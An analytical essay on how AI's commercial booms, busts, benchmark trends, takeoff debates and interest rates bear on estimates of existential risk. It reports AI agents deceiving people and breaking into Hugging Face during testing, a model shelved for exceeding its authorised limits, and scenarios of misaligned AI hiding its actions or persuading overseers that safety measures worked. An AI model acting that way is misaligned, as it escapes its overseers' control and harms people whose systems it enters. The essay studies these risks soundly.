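In *How AI's booms and busts are a distraction* (2024), Kelsey Piper, then a senior writer at Vox, accepted that an AI bust was possible. The next round of very expensive models might fail to solve problems valuable enough to pay for their training, in which case many start-ups would close and many investors would lose money. But her reasons for worrying about AI were older than ChatGPT and did not depend on the industry's finances. She saw no reason to think that AI which reasons as well as people, and much faster,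 is impossible. She argued that people will keep trying to build it because it would be enormously valuable, and that nobody yet knows how to supervise it.

Piper thought investors need to know whether the next model will be six months late, while citizens need to know where the technology is going. If a company promises to build something powerful and dangerous and then fails, she thought we should be glad of the extra time. This is a good reply to the claim that commercial failure shows AI will never be dangerous, but not really to the claim that the danger isn't close. Piper more or less grants the second claim, since we only gain time if the danger has moved further away.

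In December 2025, after GPT-5 had disappointed many people, MIT Technology Review published the journalist Garrison Lovely's interviews with people who fear AI. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Lovely's introduction to the interviews, draws on conversations with 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it. Most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and one, Jeffrey Ladish, said, "Thank God we have more time." They still thought such systems would probably come and would be extremely dangerous.

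Stuart Russell told Lovely that the case for concern "isn’t about imminence". He expected the AI bubble to burst but still thought the danger was real. These views are compatible because the first is about investors and the second is about machines that nobody has built. David Krueger, another AI safety researcher, complained that people assume he expects dangerous AI soon, or expects it to come from language models, when his argument requires neither.

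Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that experts used to think AI as capable as humans was many decades away, whereas most predictions now fall between a few years and 20 years. A delay of a year or two hardly restores the old view. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid and dangerous progress, was angrier about the disappointment's effect on policy. He called the posts by Sacks and a White House colleague "deranged and/or dishonest".

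The people Lovely interviewed have spent years on this concern, so it isn't surprising that they didn't abandon it after one product launch. We learn more from the fact that they changed their dates at all than from their continued concern. A sceptic may still fairly object that no evidence could disprove a prediction of danger that has no date attached. The best way to answer this objection is to say in advance how much a commercial failure should change our estimates.

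### How far failure should move an estimate

Economic failure here means a crash that drives several leading AI developers out of business or forces them to shrink. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a person thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will become an existential danger within 20 years. She can ask how likely such a crash would be if AI is going to become that dangerous, and how likely it would be if AI isn't.

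Even if AI will become dangerous within 20 years, it would not be surprising for the industry to crash first. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) summarises the work of the economic historian Carlota Perez, who found that technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century each went through a bubble and a crash before producing lasting value. A forecaster might therefore put the chance of economic failure at, say, 50% if danger is coming and 70% if it is not, perhaps because the technology never becomes very capable.

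Of 1,000 worlds that fit her beliefs, danger is coming in 200, and AI fails commercially in 100 of those. AI also fails commercially in 560 of the 800 worlds where danger is not coming. If she learns that AI has failed commercially, she must be in one of these 660 worlds. Danger is coming in 100 of them, so her estimate should fall from 20% to about 15%.

Commercial failure is stronger evidence against danger within three years than against danger later. If systems able to take power were less than three years away, we would expect today's models to be impressive already, customers to be paying for them, and investors to be keen to fund the next ones. There would also be little time for a crash and a recovery. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that danger is this near, and thinks AI is 10% likely to fail commercially if it is and 70% likely if it is not. Out of 1,000 possible worlds,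 danger is near in 100, and AI fails in 10 of those. It also fails in 630 of the other 900. If AI does fail, their estimate falls from 10% to 10 in 640, or less than 2%.

| | Danger within 20 years | Danger within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate beforehand | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of failure if danger is coming | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of failure if it is not | 70% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio of failure | 0.71 | 0.14 |
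| Estimate after failure | 15% | 1.6% |
| Estimate after success | 29% | 25% |

The same crash is therefore strong evidence about the danger over the next three years but weak evidence about the next 20. Hiltzik and Piper could both be right if he means the danger isn't imminent and she means it hasn't gone away.

The result for three years depends heavily on the 10%, which is based on the assumption that a nearly dangerous system would already be earning money. But a developer might keep its best system for its own research, or competition might keep prices low. If we raise the 10% to 40%, the estimate after a failure is about 6% instead of 1.6%. That is still a substantial fall, but a 6% risk within three years is not very reassuring.

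Some kinds of commercial failure are better evidence about danger than others. Heavy losses at AI developers would be common whether or not AI is an existential threat, because companies racing to build a dangerous system would also spend enormous amounts on research. The likelihood ratio for losses alone is therefore probably close to 1. Overpriced shares are also weak evidence, since investors can overpay for a technology that works. Customers who try a model for real work and then stop paying are better evidence, because they have learned something about what it can do.

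### What success would have to mean

People tend to leave out the bottom row of the table, which covers the worlds where AI avoids commercial failure. In the 20-year example, these are 100 of the 200 dangerous worlds and 240 of the 800 others. If AI does avoid commercial failure, the estimated chance of danger therefore rises from 20% to 100 in 340, or about 29%.

Someone who lowers her estimate of the danger if AI fails commercially has to raise it if AI succeeds. Before she knows the outcome, she has a 66% chance of ending up at 15% and a 34% chance of ending up at 29%, which average out to the 20% she started with. If both outcomes would lower her estimate, she should have started with a lower one.

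Anthropic's prospectus suggests that it has many of the profitable business customers McNamee could not find. Anyone who took the apparent lack of such customers as evidence against extinction should now be slightly more worried about it. I doubt many people will be, which suggests their view did not depend on profits.

Optimists about AI sometimes make the opposite inference, treating heavy investment as evidence of ability. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* calls the industry's plan to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025 "a signal that they have already seen something real", though it admits that entire sectors sometimes turn out to be mistakes, as with cryptocurrency. Both Platformer and the sceptics use money to judge what AI can do, but a better measure was available in 2025.

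### GPT-5 and the tests of ability

Profit can be evidence about danger mainly because it reflects what AI systems can do. If we can measure those abilities directly, we learn less from profit.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be very able or not, and that it will fail commercially 50% of the time if it is able and 80% of the time if it isn't. If all we know is that it failed, the chance that it is able falls from 50% to 38%. Now suppose we first gave it a test that 95% of able models and only 5% of the others pass. A pass raises the chance that it is able to 95%. If the model then fails commercially, the chance falls only to about 92%.

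August 2025 was a real example, and Lichtenberg's article describes the mood at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the release of GPT-5. That month also saw the release of the survey claiming that 95% of companies got nothing from AI, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about $1 trillion in value. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, mainly blamed GPT-5 for the nervousness in the markets. He didn't think it was a terrible model, but said it was "not the quantum leap" people had been led to expect.

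Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 had little to do with its ability. Obsolete mentions several technical bugs and OpenAI's decision, soon reversed, to cut off access to all its older models without warning. GPT-5 also got some of the best test scores of any model at the time, though many people felt it was a step backward in daily use.

METR measures AI models' ability in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, mostly of software work. It then has an AI model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

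In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum user compares METR's result for GPT-5 with those for earlier models. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The previous record was 1 hour and 50 minutes, for xAI's Grok 4, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 had reached 1 hour and 32 minutes.

GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes fits the trend. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the best models' time horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI released o3, which had a time horizon of 92 minutes, in April 2025, 113 days before GPT-5. At that rate, the time horizon should have reached 92 × 2^(113/196), or about 137 minutes, by GPT-5's release. Such a close match is partly luck, because the measurements have wide margins of error. METR estimated 162 minutes for a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes. It described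 that result as on trend too.

The model that supposedly showed AI progress had stopped was about as good as the trend of the previous six years predicted. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) even suggested that AI's ability to work autonomously might recently have been improving faster than the long-term trend.

These measurements also counted against some of the worriers' forecasts. A commenter replying to tdko pointed out that GPT-5 could do tasks of only 25 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time, whereas *AI 2027* had projected about four hours by the end of the year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also moved its predictions later. The post says that a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025 had seemed plausible. Because models did not reach it, the post concludes that full AI R&D automation before 2028, meaning AI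 systems doing all the research that produces the next ones, would probably take a breakthrough rather than steady progress. But the audio version, from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), estimates that time horizons were still growing, doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days before.

He and Hiltzik both became less worried about the very near future in response to GPT-5. Unlike Hiltzik, he could say how much less worried he was, and he had a measurement he could use to check whether he was wrong.

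In January 2026, METR published a larger set of tasks and revised its results. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the time horizon of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member, who already found their own forecasts from about a month earlier much too conservative, calculated that the long-term trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In May, with more than half the year left, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the figure projected for December.

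Merchant predicted that generative AI would decline, but he allowed for the possibility of a vastly improved model, and one arrived. Hiltzik's judgement held up for a few months. Anyone who ignored the share prices and followed METR's chart would have been much less surprised by what happened in 2026.

A long time horizon for software tasks on METR's chart does not show that a system wants power or could get it. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and experienced programmers in METR's own trial took longer with AI when models were already doing well on tests. Customers can discover such failings, so what they will pay for still provides some information that the tests miss. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger set of tasks as "nearly saturated", and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. If nobody builds harder tests, we will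 have to rely more on indirect evidence, including what businesses will pay for.

### Whether a later danger can wait

Even if commercial failure persuades us that the danger is further away, it doesn't follow that we should put off preparing for it. Russell told MIT Technology Review that if an asteroid were going to hit Earth in 2067, nobody would suggest waiting until 2066 to think about it.

The comparison seems right about timing, because what matters is how long we have relative to how long the preparations take. Suppose that learning to control very capable AI would take 15 years of research. If the danger is 10 years away, the research won't finish in time. If a crash delays the danger to 20 years from now, the research can finish in time if it starts within the next five years. In this example, the delay makes the research more worthwhile to begin, because it now has a chance of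 succeeding.

However, astronomers would know the path of Russell's asteroid, while nobody knows what dangerous AI would look like. This is the best argument for waiting. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, some of today's research on controlling them might be useless for whatever replaces them. Researchers who started in 10 years would know more about the systems they had to control.

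The strength of that argument depends on the measure. Training safety researchers and negotiating international inspections are slow and fairly cheap, and would probably be useful however the technology turned out, so it matters little to them whether the 20-year estimate is 20% or 15%. An immediate halt to training large models would be very expensive, and people would lose whatever benefits those models would have brought. The main reason to call a halt would be that the danger was very close, so a fall in the three-year estimate from 10% to 2% could reasonably change someone's mind about calling one.

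Bengio has said that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it is unacceptable. With more than eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of everyone dying is equivalent, on average, to more than 80 million deaths. If he's right, an economic failure that cut our estimate of the risk from 10% to 2% would still leave it well above the level at which we ought to act.

The obvious objection is that this kind of reasoning can justify anything, since anyone could get what they want from you by inventing a large enough threat. In a case philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill a quadrillion people. You don't believe him, but multiplying even a minuscule probability by a quadrillion deaths seems to oblige you to hand over the wallet.

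People's estimates of the risk from AI are not that small. The superforecasters, who were among the less worried groups, gave a median probability of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, for extinction by 2100. There is also evidence for the risk from AI, while the mugger has never shown anyone his magic. AI agents have already deceived people and broken into computers without anyone asking them to.

The objection has some force against particular policies. Bengio's argument gives us a reason to want a lower probability of extinction, but no way to work out which policies would lower it. A policy that reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would save more than 80,000 lives on average, which would justify a large expense. But a policy that raised the chance by the same amount would lose as many, and with effects this small we may have no idea whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. Narayanan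 and Kapoor fear that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could raise it by leaving everyone exposed to the same flaw.

Measures that would be worth having even if the chance of extinction were zero are much easier to defend. For example, better isolation and monitoring of agents during tests might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, so companies would have good reason to pay for them.

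## Whether economic change would come before danger

People who infer safety from commercial failure assume that AI will transform the economy, or at least make its developers rich, before it becomes dangerous. If they are right, an ordinary economy is a reason to worry less. But if danger can come first, the economy might look ordinary until it is too late to act. People who take the risk of extinction seriously disagree about which would come first.

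### Why profitable systems might come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made the best-known case that economic change will come before danger. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output normally grows by 3% or 4% a year, so it takes about 20 years to double.

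AI Impacts notes that Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, whereas Christiano means a few years. Christiano thinks a few years would give people time to see what was happening, try different approaches to safety and pass laws, but that we could easily waste that time.

Christiano argues that engineers can usually build a worse version of something before a good one, and that a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would have almost as large an effect. Investors would also want the worse version. If a developer could raise $10 billion to train a system able to take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise $5 billion for a system that could merely transform the economy, because they would have made enormous profits in the meantime.

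Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are a large exception. The first atomic bombs were more than a thousand times as powerful as any earlier bomb, and nobody sold a weaker version first. He thinks the best argument against his view comes from evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have never developed industrial technology. If AI develops in a similar way, the last system before the dangerous one might have little economic value. He replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their usefulness, while developers try to make each model useful, so he expects them to find profitable uses for the weaker ones.

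Even if Christiano is right, the economy might not give much warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a simple calculation in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. The figures below hold human output constant at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | |
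| 2 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles in a single year between years 5 and 6. It almost doubles over the four years before that, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But growth in year 2 is only 2% higher than it would be without AI, which people could easily mistake for an ordinary good year. Three years later, AI produces as much as all of humanity. Ruling out danger within three years based on year 2's growth would therefore have been a serious mistake.

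The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, infers what AI can do from what its developers earn. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he expects companies would spend trillions a year on AI that could do the same work. He put the developers' revenue at roughly one ten-thousandth of this level and explained the gap by saying that the models were "nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers".

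Patel calls the usual alternative explanation, that companies are slow to adopt new technology, "cope for missing capabilities". Companies hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and new employees need time to learn the job. An AI worker of human ability could read all of a company's documents in minutes, and the company could make as many copies as it liked of one that worked well. If companies aren't hiring AI workers in large numbers, the workers probably aren't good enough yet.

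This is a strong argument as long as AI workers are affordable and their developers can charge something close to a human wage. But competition could push the price far below that, and the first system as capable as a person might cost much more to run than a person costs to employ. There might also be too few chips to meet demand. Anthropic says its customers already want more computing power than it can supply.

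The gap Patel described between AI revenue and knowledge workers' wages has also narrowed. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of about $131 billion. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, their wages are about 230 times that. Patel's factor of 10,000 was a loose estimate, and the true figure in 2025 may have been closer to 1,000, but his argument is still less reassuring now than it was then. He didn't mean it to be very reassuring, since he expects human-level AI within a decade or two and thinks people underestimate how much it will change.

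Some people now treat revenue as evidence that AI is speeding up. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, cites annualised growth of 8,400% in Anthropic's revenue. That rate did not last. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, an annualised rate of about 360%.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) expect AI's economic effects to be widespread. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they dispute a view they attribute to several industry leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up research. They cite historical evidence that research and development has contributed only about 20% of labour productivity growth, according to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a summary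 and critique of their argument. They also think that research is harder to automate than it looks, because a researcher has to act independently and keep track of long projects as well as reason, and that by the time AI could do all of a researcher's job, it could do most other jobs too.

If so, a laboratory is unlikely to have fully automated researchers while AI is useless to everyone else. But this is a claim about what AI could do, and other companies might take years to use it. A laboratory could put automated researchers to work as soon as it had trained them, while a hospital might first have to negotiate a contract. It is also possible that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary jobs and most of its danger from research.

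### A point of no return before growth

In 2020, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is a poor guide to danger. He focuses on the point of no return, when we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come long before any visible disaster, for example when a developer finishes training a misaligned system. He expects our influence to decline over a period rather than disappear in a single day.

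Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances, and each would come after a delay. Kokotajlo sees no particular reason why the advances should arrive together or the delays be equally long. For example, AI that could greatly speed up the economy might arrive in 2030 and take five years to spread, so that growth rises in 2035. AI that could cause a point of no return might arrive in 2032 but take only one year to do so. The point of no return would then come in 2033, two years before the faster growth. So even if Christiano is right that useful systems will be built first, economic change may not come first.

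Kokotajlo lists nine ways danger could come before economic change, one of which is that he has missed something. Some depend on cost. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth it to a political faction that wanted a brilliant strategist, but would be far too expensive to replace millions of office workers. Others depend on secrecy, as when rival superpowers keep their best AI for themselves. A misaligned system might also succeed without conquering anyone, if it persuaded the people in charge that its safety measures had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably already be saying the same.

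He also suggests that AI might make it easier to destroy the world than to enrich it. He argues that in 2020 dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could noticeably speed up world growth. The claim about catastrophe is probably too strong, given that the RAND researchers could not find a way to cause extinction even with every nuclear weapon, though it is certainly quicker to destroy a city than to build one.

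Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. Other societies could do little to reverse this. Yet the Industrial Revolution had not begun, and world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, another copy of the essay, a reader objected that growth was already accelerating by 1700. Kokotajlo replied that this was why he had chosen that year, since the point of no return had passed by the time the acceleration was noticeable.

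He warns against relying heavily on the analogy. It also creates a problem for his argument, because conquest was profitable long before it affected world output. Spain was shipping silver from the Americas in the sixteenth century, and the Dutch East India Company was paying dividends in the seventeenth. Watching the conquerors' accounts would have given much more warning than watching world growth.

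Another objection is that AI could be useful in many more ways than it could be catastrophic, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to automate about 30% of human tasks before growth sped up, and that those tasks could well include enough for at least one route to a point of no return. This is plausible, but a company that had automated even a tenth of human work would probably be earning a great deal. Kokotajlo more or less accepts this, since he thinks the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better guide than world output. He also says growth could still come first, and claims only that it is loosely connected with danger.

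Christiano was not persuaded. He expects developers to bring AI products to market much faster than companies did with earlier technologies, in time to affect the economy before much better systems exist.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

In 2021, MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published his comments on *Takeoff speeds* and a long conversation between him and Christiano. Yudkowsky expects world output to grow at about its usual rate until everyone suddenly dies.

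His main economic reason is that laws and bureaucracy prevent most of the growth AI could bring. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer. A machine that builds houses cheaply is little use where building them is illegal. He imagines that when an AI ends the world, the company that built it will already have the technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators will still be a few years from approving it.

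He also argues that a small difference in ability can have a large effect. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes an average of 0.999 more, the reaction dies out, but if it causes 1.001 more, the reaction keeps growing. Similarly, an AI system that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, while one that can hide everything might misbehave. He also doesn't trust investors to find the right project in advance. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane on the fringe of a large industry that was spending its money on other ways to travel.

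Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would obstruct AI, especially in industries such as chips, robots and solar panels. He also argued that if a world-ending system could appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly. He expected AI to speed up AI research gradually. The pace would double, then double again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that.

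Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on, without much success. Yudkowsky said that 10% economic growth in one year, clearly due to AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, but they couldn't find an equally good early sign of Yudkowsky's. This is a weakness in Yudkowsky's position. He predicts an ordinary economy until AI causes a catastrophe, and someone who thinks AI is harmless also predicts an ordinary economy, so seeing one can't help us choose between the two views.

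Events since then fit Christiano's view somewhat better. He guessed in 2021 that OpenAI's early coding model, Codex, might start by earning less than $10 million a year and then double its value annually. Five doublings would bring that to about $320 million. Sales of language models have grown much faster, and Anthropic alone now has annualised revenue of $81 billion. But it got there through a long series of models, most of them somewhat better than the last, rather than through one prototype that went from useless to overwhelming. Yudkowsky did allow for large profits in lightly regulated fields such as coding, and none of this shows whether the final step to dangerous AI would be sudden.

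Neither side is certain about fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives it about one chance in three. Kokotajlo, using Christiano's definition, put the chance at about 85%. We can use these figures to estimate how much ordinary growth should reassure us.

Suppose that dangerous AI is less than three years away in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, and that a slow takeoff would already be visible in the growth figures. With Christiano's figure, growth would still look ordinary in about 33 of those 100 worlds and in all of the other 900. Ordinary growth would therefore lower the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 3.5%, or to only 8.6% with Kokotajlo's figure. These reductions are probably too large, because a slow takeoff might be barely visible three years ahead, as in the table above.

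### The lag between invention and output

New technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. The large gains came in the 1920s. Owners had built each factory around one steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with one large electric motor achieved little. Giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory around the work helped much more.

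Measured productivity can even fall at first, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 workers make 100 chairs a day. Their employer has 10 of them spend a year working out how to use a new technology, so output falls to 90 chairs a day and productivity seems to have dropped by 10%. The next year, all 100 make chairs again and produce 120 a day. The 10 workers had developed a better way of working, which is valuable, but statisticians do not count it as output.

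A lag in adoption delays AI's effects on the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and would also delay any danger that depends on people using AI. But it means that AI could be far more capable than one would guess from the output figures. If slow adoption explains AI's disappointing returns, those returns aren't evidence that AI has limited abilities.

Whether economic change would come before danger depends largely on whether danger also lags behind what AI can do. It would if people lost control by gradually handing their decisions to AI, because they would have to adopt the AI first. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them, so that danger came without a lag. If Patel is right that capable AI workers would be easy to employ, the economic lag will shrink as AI improves, and economic output will become a better guide to what AI can do.

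One way to avoid the problem is to define takeoff by what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Its best estimate is that the second kind would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, for example, that would take four years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the report, predicts that AI will automate AI research before the wider economy.

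### Automation inside the laboratories

A developer can use its own models to build better ones, and this will not show up in its customers' profits. Patel's interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers how laboratories are moving computing power from serving customers to research. Anthropic's prospectus showed that most of the company's computing power already went to research, training and its own use of Claude.

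In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude was in charge of the work under human supervision. Anthropic cautions that it used its own models to make these ratings, and that a model may not accurately rate how much a model contributed. The company was also about to sell shares, which gave it a reason to appear far ahead. Even so, rating errors could explain the whole increase only if they had grown a great deal in those six months.

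The figure doesn't mean that research at Anthropic became 26% faster. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain was presumably smaller, since Claude's share also took time and people had to check it. But cheap AI labour might also let researchers try experiments they would never otherwise have attempted.

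OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

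Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) find that these feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Progress in AI is speeding up further progress, but each gain leads to a smaller one. In the earlier example about Thorstad's argument, a first gain of 10 points led to a total of 20, because each gain was half the one before. If each gain were 90% of the one before, the total would be 100 points. At 99% it would be 1,000, and at 100% it would grow without limit.

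These numbers give some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Researchers at a laboratory close to the threshold ought to notice that they are close, because total gains become very large before they become unlimited. But an increase from 99% to 101% could look minor at the time. People outside the laboratory might notice neither the large gains nor the crossing of the threshold unless the developer told them or sold the better models.

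So far, developers have sold their models. In the year before Claude reached 26%, Anthropic's revenue grew enormously, while McKinsey found no increase in the share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings. The automation of AI research has come before any clear effect on most customers' profits, as Kokotajlo's argument would lead us to expect, but not before the developer earned revenue. If Anthropic's sales collapsed because customers stopped finding new models useful, that would be a much better reason to doubt that dangerous AI was near than flat productivity figures are.

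### When danger holds back revenue

A developer might also earn less because its model is dangerous. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

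Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions to withhold or restrict models weaken the premise that a developer would turn a system's value into profit before it became dangerous. As an invented example, suppose 60 out of 100 safe models sell badly because customers don't find them useful. Of 100 dangerous models, which are generally more capable, only 20 sell badly for that reason, but another 40 sell badly because developers withhold or restrict them. Sixty models in each group then sell badly, so poor sales don't help us judge whether a model is dangerous.

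A sceptic could answer that OpenAI benefits from describing its products as too powerful to sell. That suspicion is reasonable about any company, but it explains the restrictions on Astra better than it explains the shelved release, because saying that a model ignores its limits is likely to discourage companies from letting it use their computers.

This also shows that the same fault can make a model both dangerous and hard to sell. An agent that exceeds its authority may delete a customer's files or break into someone else's network. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poor control to be bad for business, so they could fairly count OpenAI's decision to hold the model back in their favour. But if customers reject a model because it doesn't stay within its limits, that isn't evidence that the model is safe.

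It is hard to say how much revenue these decisions cost OpenAI. The company missed its internal revenue target that autumn, and the Journal mainly blamed the slow start of GPT-6.2. Investors couldn't tell from the revenue figures alone how much OpenAI lost because customers didn't want its models and how much it lost by choosing not to sell them.

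## What financial markets imply about extinction

Unlike a company's revenue, which depends on what its customers want now, the price of a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next 30 years. If many investors thought AI would soon make everyone rich or kill everyone, bond prices ought to reflect it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this idea to make an argument about interest rates, so the argument applies whether or not AI companies make money.

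### Why boom and doom would both raise interest rates

A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People save and lend because they expect the money to be useful later. They have little reason to save if they expect to be ten times richer in a decade, and none if they expect to be dead by then. Either expectation would make people save less and borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

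Economists call the formula for this the Ramsey rule. With the chance of extinction written separately, it is:

Real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (weight × expected growth)

r = ρ + x + σg

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year. The weight measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The table uses a weight of 1, which means an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

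| What people expect | Impatience | Yearly chance of extinction | Growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Danger | 1% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Boom | 1% | 0% | 10% | 11% |

A real interest rate of 8% could mean that people see a 5% chance of extinction every year, or that they expect 7% growth and no danger, and we can't infer from the rate alone which they expect. A low rate is more informative, because it is hard to reconcile with a widespread expectation of either rapid growth or a high risk of extinction.

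Rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%, and a year earlier Britain had sold a 50-year bond at −2.4%. If investors had been certain of 30% growth, the formula would have given a rate of 31%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

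### How much danger is compatible with low rates

Low real interest rates are good evidence only against danger that is both large and near. The worried group in the forecasting project described earlier put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. If we treat that as a risk of extinction and spread it evenly over the years, it comes to about 0.3% a year, which would add about 0.3 percentage points to the real rate. The sceptics' 0.12% would add almost nothing. The difference between the two forecasts would therefore affect the real rate less than many ordinary movements in the bond market do.

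A 20% chance of extinction within ten years would add about 2.2 points, which would be much harder to miss. This fits Chow and colleagues' claims, since the only timelines they say markets "decisively" reject are those under ten years.

The formula also leaves out permanent disempowerment. People who lived through it would still want their savings, so the prospect might not affect interest rates.

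Uncertainty can lower real interest rates even when people expect growth. Suppose people think their consumption is equally likely to rise by 20% next year or fall by 10%. Average expected growth is 5%, and if they were certain of it, the real rate would be about 6%. But because each dollar would matter more to them if their consumption fell, they save more to protect themselves, and the rate is only about 3.9%.

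Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the argument using interest rates and professional forecasts from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates tended to rise by about half a point. This supports the argument but suggests a weight on growth nearer 0.5 than 1. With a weight of 0.5, 10% growth would give a real rate of 6% instead of 11%. However, changes in expected growth explained no more than 10% of the variation in real rate changes. These figures come from a preliminary draft.

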